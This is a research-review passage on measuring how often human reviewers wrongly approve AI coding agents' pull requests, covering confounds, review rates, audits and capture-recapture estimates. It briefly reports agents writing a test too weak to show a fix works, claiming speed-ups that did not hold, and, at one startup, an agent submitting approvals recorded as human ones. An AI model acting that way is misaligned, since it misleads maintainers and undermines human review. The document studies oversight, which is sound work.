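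Whether a project is new or mature can affect the measures in opposite ways. Developers rewrite and undo a lot of code in a new project, which raises churn and revert rates. But a new project also has few users to find bugs, which lowers the number of follow-up fixes. In these invented figures, agents do most of their work in new projects:

| | Agents' changes with a later fix | People's changes with a later fix |
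|---|---|---|
| New projects | 24 of 800 (3%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Mature projects | 24 of 200 (12%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Together | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |

Agents' changes need fixes more often in both kinds of project but look much better in the total. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. Across all projects, agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review activity than the others. But when they compared pull requests within the same project and adjusted for the number of files, those with more review activity had higher odds of needing a later fix.

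Most of the studies here prevent this kind of reversal by comparing code only within projects. The choice of projects still matters because agents do well in some and badly in others. Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and found large differences that chance could not explain. Six characteristics, including technical debt and the share of pull requests merged without review, accounted for only 6% of the variation. Two samples of projects could therefore give different answers for reasons nobody has identified.

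### Short and long observation

Machine-written code can look better or worse than human code depending on how long researchers track it. In Rahman and colleagues' data, developers had changed 9.6% of the human lines thirty days after the merge, compared with 11.8% of Devin's and 11.2% of the other agents'. The order reversed about 45 to 60 days after the merge. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 25.0% of the human lines, 21.5% of Devin's and 20.1% of the other agents'.

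Neither overall difference was statistically reliable. Still, the pattern fits the second conflict, since Popescu and colleagues followed code for three weeks and Rahman and Shihab for at least five months. It fits the results for bug fixes less well, because the gap that Xia and Miller found didn't close over time.

A short study can bias a comparison of defects in either direction, depending on how easy the mistakes are to notice. If agents' mistakes are more obvious than people's, developers will find them sooner, and a short study will make agents look worse than they are. If agents' mistakes are harder to notice, as when a fix is plausible but incorrect, a short study will make agents look better than they are.

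### Faults that nobody has found yet

People find faults sooner in code they use heavily. Suppose 6% of agents' changes and 4% of people's are defective, but users find 30% of the agents' faults during the study and 60% of people's. The researcher then counts faults in 1.8% of agents' changes and 2.4% of people's, so the agents look better. This could easily happen when a study covers many small projects. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, Codex's pull requests went to repositories with no stars much more often than people's did.

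Comparing code within one project helps, but some files in a project change more often than others. When Rahman and Shihab adjusted for each file's age, recent changes and similar details, their hazard ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.88, so some of the agents' advantage came from working on files that were less likely to change anyway.

Agents' code can also look worse if teams distrust it, test it more thoroughly after the merge, and find faults they would have missed in a colleague's work. None of these studies measured how hard teams looked for faults, so the size of this effect is unknown.

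### Results from older agents

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, whose agent pull requests end in July 2025. The results may not apply to later versions of the same agents, because a company can replace the model behind an agent without renaming it.

The disagreement isn't limited to the agents of early 2025, since two of the comparisons in the table extend into 2026 and show much the same split as the earlier ones. Xia and Miller found more bug fixes to agents' lines in data up to May 2026, while Gupta found fewer reverts of Codex's and Claude's pull requests that spring. Xia and Miller also compared overall survival for August 2025 to May 2026 alone and found about the same gap as for the whole period. But they combined all agents and versions, so they could have missed an improvement from one model to the next.

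There are some hints of improvement in the 2025 data. In Rahman and Shihab's study, the hazard ratio for Devin's code merged from mid-May onwards was 0.61, well below its overall ratio. But only 133 of Devin's pull requests were that recent, and they may have come from different projects than the earlier ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found a drop in traced bugs, but it's hard to connect to any new model because their four periods began and ended on different dates in different projects.

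The mix of tools has also changed. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Claude Code made half of the commits that Khosravani and Mockus attributed to eight AI tools, which did not include Copilot. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study of follow-up fixes includes hardly any of Claude Code's work.

The exact rates, the ranking of agents and the share of faults that agents repair themselves are the conclusions most likely to be out of date. The finding that lines written by agents need bug fixes at a higher rate is more recent, but it doesn't cover agents released after May 2026.

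Newer data will also be harder to interpret because more of the code recorded as human may come from AI. If agents' changes remain twice as likely as people's to be defective, but unmarked AI code grows from 10% to 50% of the human group, the observed ratio of defect rates would fall from 1.8 to 1.3. Agents would seem to have improved even though their code was no better.

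## Does a defect found after merging show that a reviewer judged wrongly?

A defect found after merging doesn't by itself show that a reviewer made a mistake. Suppose the shop's product page crashes because customers have withdrawn every rating for a product, and a developer merges a correction that makes the agent's check use `valid`. A researcher would record a follow-up fix to the agent's change. Any of these five histories could lie behind it:

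- Nobody reviewed the change. The maintainers had set the repository to merge agents' pull requests as soon as the tests passed.
- A reviewer missed a visible fault. The line that discards blanks was directly below the agent's check.
- The reviewer couldn't have seen the fault. The ratings came from an outside service whose documentation promised that a list would never consist only of blanks, and the promise was false.
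- The reviewer accepted the fault knowingly. She saw that withdrawn ratings would still crash the page, but merged the change to stop the more common crash that afternoon and opened a new problem report about the rest.
- The code was right when it merged. Customers couldn't withdraw ratings until the shop added that option a month later.

Only the reviewer who missed the visible fault clearly misjudged the change. Merging without review may be a bad policy, but in that case nobody judged the change. The reviewer who knowingly merged an incomplete fix may have made the best choice available, and her decision counts as overacceptance only if she should have sent the change back.

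Project records sometimes distinguish these histories. A pull request may have no reviewer, a comment may read "TODO: handle withdrawn ratings", or the commit history may show that the shop added withdrawals later. To tell whether a reviewer missed a fault or no reviewer could have seen it, someone has to read the change with only the information the reviewer had.

### Missed faults and hidden faults

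Even then, the two are hard to tell apart. A reviewer couldn't tell from the agent's two added lines alone that they could crash the page of best-rated products, but would find out by looking up every use of `average_rating`. Whether missing the fault counts as the reviewer's mistake depends on how much searching a project can reasonably expect.

Many developers believe that agents' code makes both problems worse. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled engineering blogs and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the passages about code review, and the researchers used those passages to build a theory of how agents affect review.

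One part of the theory is "surface plausibility". Agents tend to write tidy, conventional code, and developers report that this reassures reviewers, who then read less closely. Faults that reviewers miss for this reason are visible in the code.

The intent behind an agent's change can also be lost. A reviewer can ask a colleague why a change works as it does, but when an agent wrote it, there may be nobody who made that decision. Even a careful reviewer can't tell whether returning `None` is a mistake or what the shop wanted if the shop's problem report doesn't specify what to show for an unrated product.

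Agarwal and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses and did not test them. Their sources are opinions. Some come from companies that sell review tools, and some may be AI-written.

### How much review takes place

Pull requests from the agents of early 2025 were often merged without review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories, merged or not, and found that 61.4% had no recorded review by a human or an AI. AI tools alone reviewed another 22.7%, so about 84% had no visible human involvement. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite the best-known figure, 61.4%, as the share without recorded human review, but it leaves out the pull requests that only AI tools reviewed.

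The picture changes in repositories where the dataset also has pull requests by people.

| | Agents, all popular repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing work by agents about as often as work by humans. The overall figure is low mostly because of the other repositories, where 74% of agent pull requests had no recorded review.

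On agents' pull requests, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. A request like that shows that somebody looked at the check's result, but not that they read the code. The remaining comments include short ones such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

These counts can also miss real reviews. Duma and colleagues had to class a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though a maintainer may have read and approved it without commenting. The 61.4% figure therefore probably overstates the share of pull requests that nobody read.

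The person who accepts an agent's change is often the one who requested it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of human ones. With Codex, that account is usually the developer's own. Such a developer may read the code carefully, but if they forgot about withdrawn ratings when writing the request, they may well forget about them again when checking the result.

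Some repositories merge pull requests automatically. Branco, Canelas and colleagues (2026), in *LGTM! Characteristics of Auto-Merged LLM-based Agentic PRs*, report that this is more common for agents' pull requests than for people's. Repositories tend to merge either all of their agent pull requests automatically or none, and more mature projects usually merge none this way.

An automatic merge can still follow a human review. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined 54 pull requests that a bot account had merged. A person had completed a review before the merge in 33 of them. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set the rule under which the bot merged them.

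Recorded reviews also seldom led to visible changes. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 364 merged agent pull requests. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer's feedback had led to a revision or that a reviewer had added commits. They found one or the other in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests but in only one of Codex's 167. A correct change should merge without revision, so Codex's low count doesn't show that its reviewers were careless.

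### Merged in half a minute

Some pull requests seem to be merged too quickly for anyone to review them. In Popescu and colleagues' sample from June to August 2025, the median Codex pull request merged half a minute after it opened, compared with about 24 minutes for people's pull requests. Among the most-starred third of repositories, the median for people rose to about ten hours, while three quarters of Codex's merged pull requests still took less than an hour.

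The half minute is measured from when the pull request opens. That is too short to read even a modest change carefully, but the developer may have read the code earlier. Popescu and colleagues point out that Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves it, and suggest developers may review its work in the chat interface. If so, the pull request would only move finished work into the repository.

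This is a good reason not to treat fast merges as unreviewed, but it doesn't show that the earlier review took place. GitHub doesn't record what a developer read in another program, and a developer can approve the opening of a pull request without reading any code. Most of the Codex pull requests were in repositories with no stars, where many developers work alone and have no colleague to wait for.

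### Review rates in 2026

More recent figures suggest that projects now review agents' work more often. Agarwal and colleagues gathered the full pull request histories of repositories in a public collection of agents' work. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

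However, it matters who reviewed the change. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined it was the developer who had used the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible.

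Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how often merged pull requests in open-source AI projects were reviewed by a person other than the author. Their data run to June 2026, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use were reviewed, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. This gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active contributors probably account for it.

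Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, mostly with automation. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume, whether or not they showed signs of AI use.

By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. These figures are consistent with reviewers writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. Reviewers may have paid less attention to each line, or more of the lines may have been routine.

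### Worse submissions or laxer review?

Even if researchers could find every defect in merged code and exclude those that no reviewer could have caught, they couldn't tell from the number left how well the reviewers judged. That number also depends on how many defects the agents submit.

A simple model separates the two. Let *p* be the share of submitted changes that are defective, *m* the false approval rate (the share of defective changes that reviewers approve) and *c* the share of correct changes that they approve. If every approved change merges, *pm* of all submissions are defective changes that merge, and (1 − *p*)*c* are correct ones that merge. The defective share of merged changes, *d*, is therefore

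*d* = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

The table applies this to 1,000 submissions, with *c* at 90% throughout.

| | Starting point | Worse submissions | Laxer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective share of submissions (*p*) | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| False approval rate (*m*) | 30% | 30% | 47% |
| Defective changes merged | 30 | 45 | 47 |
| Correct changes merged | 810 | 765 | 810 |
| Defective share of merges (*d*) | 3.6% | 5.6% | 5.5% |

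The defective share of merges could rise from 3.6% to about 5.5% because agents submit worse code to equally good reviewers, or because reviewers become laxer and start approving nearly half of the defective changes they see. A researcher who sees only the rise can't tell which happened.

Unreviewed merges can produce the same rise without any reviewer becoming less careful. Suppose 250 of the original 1,000 submissions merge without review, and reviewers judge the other 750 exactly as before. About 48 defective changes and 832 correct ones then merge, so 5.4% of merged changes are defective.

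It might seem that the number of rejected changes would settle the matter. At the starting point, reviewers approve 84% of submissions. But they would also approve 84%, with the same 3.6% of merges defective, in either of these situations:

- 15% of submissions are defective, and reviewers approve 20% of the defective changes and 95% of the correct ones.
- 5% of submissions are defective, and reviewers approve 60% of the defective changes and 85% of the correct ones.

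So a modest uncertainty about what share of correct changes reviewers approve can leave the false approval rate anywhere between 20% and 60%. Field studies don't measure that share, but it must be below 100%. Peralta and colleagues attribute 31.2% of rejections to constraints in how the project works rather than clear failures by the agent, and they could find no reason for another 33.1%.

The model also applies to comparisons between agents and people. In terms of odds, it becomes

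*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*m* ÷ *c*].

The first bracket depends on the quality of the submissions and the second on the reviewers. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, agents' merged changes had 1.62 times the odds of a verified follow-up fix. If faults are equally likely to come to light in both groups, and reviewers approve correct changes equally often, several explanations fit:

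- Agents submit defective changes at 1.62 times the odds for people, and reviewers treat both groups alike.
- The submissions are equally good, but reviewers approve 49% of agents' defective changes and 30% of people's.
- Reviewers are stricter with agents, approving 20% of their defective changes against 30% of people's, and the odds that an agent's submission is defective are 2.4 times as high.

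If the last possibility is true, reviewers protect projects from agents' mistakes better than from people's. The same field result could therefore occur because reviewers accept agents' work too readily or because they review it unusually strictly.

### Approving more and commenting less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of reviewers in 2025, ran into this problem. It followed 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of the reviews, the average number of comments per review on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79.

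Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably getting used to agents' code and checking it less. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust good code would have approved more of it but inspected it as closely as before. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

The drop in comments is weak evidence for this, because the number of comments depends on how many faults there are to find as well as how hard reviewers look. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more of it and have less to comment on. In the model, either a fall in *p* or a rise in *m* can increase approvals. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the study.

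Their comparison with human pull requests doesn't resolve this either. In the same repositories, the approval rate fell for people's work and rose for agents', so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone, but better agents would also produce that pattern.

Stronger support comes from a statistical model that included both the date and the number of agent pull requests each person had already reviewed. Approval rose with experience but hardly at all with the date, and improvements to the agents should have shown up as an effect of the date. However, the effects of date and experience are hard to separate because everyone's experience grows over time. Experienced users may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions, which would improve the submissions.

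The approval rate here is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of one in three for that pull request. If the reviewer comments only once before approving the next one, the rate is one in two, although the reviewer accepted both.

### Do less-reviewed changes need more repairs?

If review catches defects, agents' code should need more repair in projects that review less of it. Xia and Miller found a link in this direction in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* A project's hazard ratio for agents' lines, which they call its agentic maintenance burden, was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of its pull requests that merged without review.

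The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for those ten points of about 0.1% to 12%. Review was the only one of six project characteristics with a statistically significant link. Xia and Miller see a broader pattern in which weaker safeguards go with a higher burden. Their estimate for tests doesn't fit that pattern, because projects where test files made up more of the changed files had a higher burden, though chance could explain that result.

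The measure is also a weak indicator of reviewers' mistakes. The burden includes every later change to the agents' lines, such as rewriting them for a new feature. The share without review covers all merged pull requests, including those written by people. A project that skips review may be young or have a single developer, and either could affect how often its code changes.

The evidence for individual pull requests is mixed. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, less review went with slightly more fixes across all projects, but within a project, more review went with more fixes. A pull request with ten times as many review items as another in the same project had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, while time under review made no reliable difference.

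The extra faults probably arise because difficult changes attract more review and also contain more faults, some of which remain after the review. This is more likely than review causing the faults. Suppose a project merges 500 hard changes and 500 easy ones, and reviewers look thoroughly at 400 of the hard ones and 100 of the easy ones. Thorough review halves the share that later need a fix, from 20% to 10% for hard changes and from 4% to 2% for easy ones. The thoroughly reviewed changes would still need later fixes more often than the rest, at 8.4% compared with 7.2%.

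Of the 500 thoroughly reviewed changes, 42 (8.4%) later need a fix, compared with 36 (7.2%) of the other 500. The thoroughly reviewed changes look worse even though thorough review prevented half of their faults. Adjusting for the number of files only partly corrects the comparison, because a small change to a payment system can be harder than a large change to the documentation.

Other results also fit this explanation. Pull requests with many commits had higher odds of a later fix. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of merging by 2.7% for people's pull requests but lowered them by 2.8% for agents' pull requests. They suggest that heavy review may be a sign of how much correction a change needs.

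Reviewers may also make later fixes more likely because they learn how the code works. Someone who spent an hour reviewing a change is more likely to recognise its fault when a customer complains, and to repair it within the study's 30-day window. A fault in a change nobody read could take longer to trace.

The opposite result across all projects may come from differences between agents. Codex's pull requests had the highest rate of verified fixes, and they rarely received comments in Popescu and colleagues' sample. Copilot's pull requests had a lower rate and received more review than those of the other agents. Combining the two agents' pull requests therefore links less review with more verified fixes, even if review made no difference to either agent's code.

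## How could wrong approvals be measured more directly?

Researchers can take a random sample of reviewed changes and ask independent experts to judge each one again, instead of waiting for somebody to repair a change. The sample has to include changes that the original reviewers rejected.

### Reviewing a sample again

Researchers can't calculate the false approval rate without auditing the rejected changes too. Suppose reviewers accept 800 of 1,000 agent pull requests and reject 200, and 4% of the accepted ones, or 32, are defective. If half of the rejected ones are also defective, the reviewers saw 132 defective changes and approved 24% of them. If only a tenth of the rejected ones are defective, the reviewers saw 52 defective changes and approved 62% of them. An audit of accepted changes alone would find a 4% defect rate in both cases.

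Alam and colleagues found that maintainers also close pull requests for reasons of timing or workflow, so researchers can't count every rejection as a caught defect. *MathlibPR* (2026) examined the history of 30 randomly chosen pull requests that never merged into Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. It found a documented technical concern in 20, and only 16 of those concerns applied to the version examined.

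Such an audit is expensive because defects are fairly rare among accepted changes. The number of changes needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*².

For a defect rate of 4% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.0384 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,475 merged changes. At half an hour each, judging them would take about 740 hours of expert work, or twice that if two people judge every change. The sample of rejected changes can be smaller. If half of all rejected changes are defective, a sample of about 385 is enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points. In the example above, the two samples together would give a false approval rate of 24%, plus or minus about five points.

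Finding out whether a problem exists takes much less work. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for AI-assisted research explain their work to an auditor, in meetings of perhaps 90 minutes. If 5% of contributions would fail, 45 random audits have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. A failure could justify a closer look, but 45 audits wouldn't be enough to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 3% one. The audits also test people's understanding of the code rather than its correctness.

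The closest precedent for a blind re-review is *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects judged 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all but a few had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the SWE-bench benchmark. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before.

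Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Even after adjusting for this baseline, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Because the baseline comes from just 47 human patches, its true value could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers rated about 85% of the merged human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their refusals probably concerned details. The 68% acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that a third of these patches were defective. An audit of wrong approvals would have to record faults separately from style issues, as METR's reviewers did by giving a main reason for each refusal.

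METR's study also differs from an audit of real merges in several ways:

- Nobody had approved the AI patches before, so the study couldn't show whether an earlier reviewer had made a mistake.
- Each agent had one attempt, whereas a real contributor can revise a change after comments.
- The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, and they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests.
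- They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects.

Hiding who wrote a change takes more than removing the author's name. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021) withheld authors' identities in 5,217 live code reviews by 300 engineers at Google, and the reviewers could frequently guess who had written the code. Agents may be even easier to recognise. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a set of fixes meant to speed up programs and found that the median description was 39 words long for Codex and 393 for Copilot. Auditors need to know what a change was for, so someone would have to rewrite the descriptions in a common style rather than remove them.

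The auditors may also disagree with each other. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), three people each used their own criteria to judge 52 patches that had passed their tests. Pairwise agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.19 to 0.39. The three then wrote a shared set of requirements, which an audit should have from the start.

Experts' time can be saved by sending them only the disputed cases. *SecProbe* (2026) collected two separate ratings for each of 353 security patches, and an expert examined the 41 whose ratings were far apart. The expert judged 29 of these incomplete. This process identified eight incomplete patches among the 100 that had passed their tests. The true number may be higher, because the expert never saw patches that both raters had wrongly approved.

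Auditors miss faults too. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an AI-written version of the search tool grep that lacked an option listed in its manual. Four rounds of auditing and two sets of tests failed to catch the omission.

False alarms distort the result even more when defects are rare. If 4% of changes are defective, and auditors find 80% of those but wrongly flag 2% of the sound changes, they will report a defect rate of 5.1%, and more than a third of the changes they flag will be sound. A good safeguard is to require evidence for each finding, such as an input on which the program fails.

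### Running new tests on merged fixes

Researchers can also search for such inputs by running new tests on changes that projects have already merged. Qi and colleagues did this for 30 merged agent fixes from 2025 meant to make programs faster. They built each program with and without the fix and timed the same operation at three workload sizes, 12 times per version.

Eighteen of the 30 fixes delivered the improvement their pull requests claimed, three helped less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The team also generated tests for the changed lines and found that 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs the existing tests didn't reach. Some of those differences may be harmless.

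The tests that come with a fix can be too weak to show whether it works. In rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, an agent added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix, so the test passes even if the fix doesn't work.

These results don't give a rate for agents' fixes in general, because Qi and colleagues chose fixes that changed a test and could run without a network, database or user interface. They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes and reproduced the claimed improvement in only six, but they used fewer runs and a different standard for that group. The two results therefore can't be combined into a false approval rate, although a study that tested accepted and rejected fixes the same way could produce one.

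Speed is easy to compare between versions, but checking correctness requires telling intended changes from mistakes. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that uses the pull request's description to make this distinction. A language model writes tests for the changed code, and Testora runs them on the old and new versions. If the outputs differ, a language model judges whether the description explains the difference.

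In one case, a pull request to the scientific library SciPy was supposed to change only which kinds of array a function could handle. But it also changed the function's result for the same numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285, and nobody noticed before the merge.

Testora found 19 regressions across hundreds of pull requests from four Python projects. Pradel did not select the pull requests for AI authorship. He reported 13 of the regressions, and the developers confirmed 10. Each check took about 12 minutes and cost $0.003 in model fees. But Testora's judgements had a precision of only 58% and a recall of 60%, so a person would still have to examine each alarm. Most differences in behaviour are harmless, and they are frequent. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, built a later tool to reach more of the changed code, and it found some difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests.

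Testora would need some changes before researchers could use it to count wrong approvals. It discards any difference that later commits have altered, because Pradel wanted to report bugs that still existed. Faults that have since been repaired are just as important to a study of past approvals.

Comparing two versions also misses fixes that leave part of a bug in place. Testora ignores tests that fail on both versions. In the shop, a test with two withdrawn ratings would fail on both, so Testora would ignore it.

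The test that a developer writes when repairing a fault could show whether an agent's approved change introduced that fault or left it in place. Researchers would run the test on the code from just before and just after the agent's change. If it failed on both versions, the agent left an old fault in place. If it passed on the first and failed on the second, the agent's change introduced the fault. This takes little effort once the old versions run, but it works only for faults that somebody has found and written a test for.

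### Judging what the reviewer could have seen

A failing test shows that a merged change was defective, but not that its reviewer should have noticed. To judge that, researchers can trace each confirmed defect to its pull request and read what the reviewer had at the time: the changed lines, the description, the test results and the comments. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which AI companies analyse their defects together with the human and automated review they received.

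Such a reading can find faults that are visible in the changed lines, as in one case from Qi and colleagues. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio display library, used Codex for a 19-line fix meant to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. The new code checks a field to see whether it can reuse the stored data but never sets that field, so the program still recomputes the data. The owner merged the fix after four minutes, without a comment.

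An empty comment thread doesn't show whether the owner read the code, and such threads are common. Qi and colleagues found 306 fixes that developers had opened with their own agents and then merged themselves. Of the 209 merged within an hour, 97% had no human comment.

Hindsight is the other difficulty, because a fault looks obvious to someone who already knows where it is. A fairer method would give the original pull request to perhaps ten new reviewers, mixed in with sound changes and with a realistic time limit. If eight of them found the fault, the first reviewer probably should have too, but if only one did, it was well hidden. Each defect would need ten reviews, plus reviews of the sound changes, so the method would suit a few dozen cases rather than thousands.

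The result would be the share of known defects that a reviewer could reasonably have caught. It would not account for defects that nobody has found, and if a defect were traced incorrectly, the reviewers would examine the wrong pull request.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of defects. Suppose an audit of a project's merged changes finds 40 defects, user reports reveal 30, and 12 are on both lists. The audit found 12 of the users' 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all defects, its 40 defects imply a total of

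40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 58 different defects, so 42 remain unseen.

Software engineers have used the idea for decades. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's findings as one catch and applied the method to 13 review sessions. They couldn't check their estimates at the time because nobody knew the true number of defects. The method takes little work if a project already has both lists, but small overlaps make it imprecise. With 12 shared defects, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

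A larger problem is that some faults are easier to find than others. Auditors and users both tend to find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. In this invented project, the lists are the same size as before, but the true total is 200:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the code | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Found by the audit | 28 | 12 | 40 |
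| Reported by users | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| On both lists | 11 | 1 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100, so it misses half of the faults. Plausible but incorrect fixes are likely to be among the hard ones.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If 10 of the audit's 40 findings are false alarms that no user reported, the correct calculation is 30 × 30 ÷ 12, or 75. The estimate is also too high if auditors and users tend to notice different kinds of fault, or if researchers don't recognise that two reports describe the same fault.

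### Comparing reviewers and changing the rules

Researchers can test whether reviewers are more lenient with agents than with people by comparing how the same reviewer treats changes from each. This removes differences in strictness between reviewers. Researchers still need an audit to establish which changes were defective, and the agents' and people's changes should be similar in size and difficulty.

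The researchers also have to know that the reviewer was a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, identified 57 merges in which an agent built the change and an agent submitted the approval, although the record showed two people.

Some teams assign each pull request to the next reviewer in a rotation. Strict and lenient reviewers then get similar work by chance, so a difference in later defects is more likely to come from the reviewing. Suppose two reviewers each get 100 changes. The lenient one approves 90, 6 of which prove defective, and the strict one approves 70, 3 of which prove defective. If the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one would, the 20 extra approvals contain 3 defective changes, or 15%.

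The calculation needs no audit of rejected changes, and the data already exist wherever a team keeps its assignment records. But it measures only the faults that the extra leniency lets through, because faults that both reviewers miss cancel out. It also fails if colleagues swap assignments, for example by passing difficult changes to the strictest person. Real numbers would have to be much larger than these to rule out chance.

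If a project starts to require human approval for every agent pull request, researchers can also check whether later defects become rarer than in similar projects that kept their old rules. However, the new rule may coincide with other changes, such as a better agent, and developers may not follow it as expected. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, six pull requests merged within a minute, before their tests had started and without approval of their final versions. This broke no rule because the approval requirement didn't cover the intermediate branches they merged into.

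Companies can avoid some of these problems by running an experiment. Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study shows that a large company can change what its reviewers see during ordinary work. A company could show the agent's name in a random half of reviews, then audit both halves to see whether the name affects which faults reviewers catch.

### Planting faults on purpose

The most direct way to measure wrong approvals would be to submit changes with known faults and count how many of those changes reviewers approve. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested AI reviewers this way on a closed set of eight cases. One set-up found the planted defect in 18 of 24 trials and another in 14. The trials were three repeats of the same eight cases, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate cases would, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

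Planting faults in a live project without consent is hard to justify. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, would spend time reviewing worthless changes for a study they never agreed to join. If they approved a faulty change, it could reach users, who haven't agreed to the risk. The deception can also make maintainers suspicious of honest contributors. In 2021, Linux kernel maintainers stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately faulty patches to study the review process.

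Researchers can avoid most of the harm by using a private copy of the project, or by asking maintainers to agree in advance to receive some faulty changes at unannounced times. In the second case, someone who knows which changes are faulty has to block them before they merge. Reviewers who have agreed to such a test will probably read more carefully than usual, at least for the first few weeks, so the measured false approval rate may be too low.
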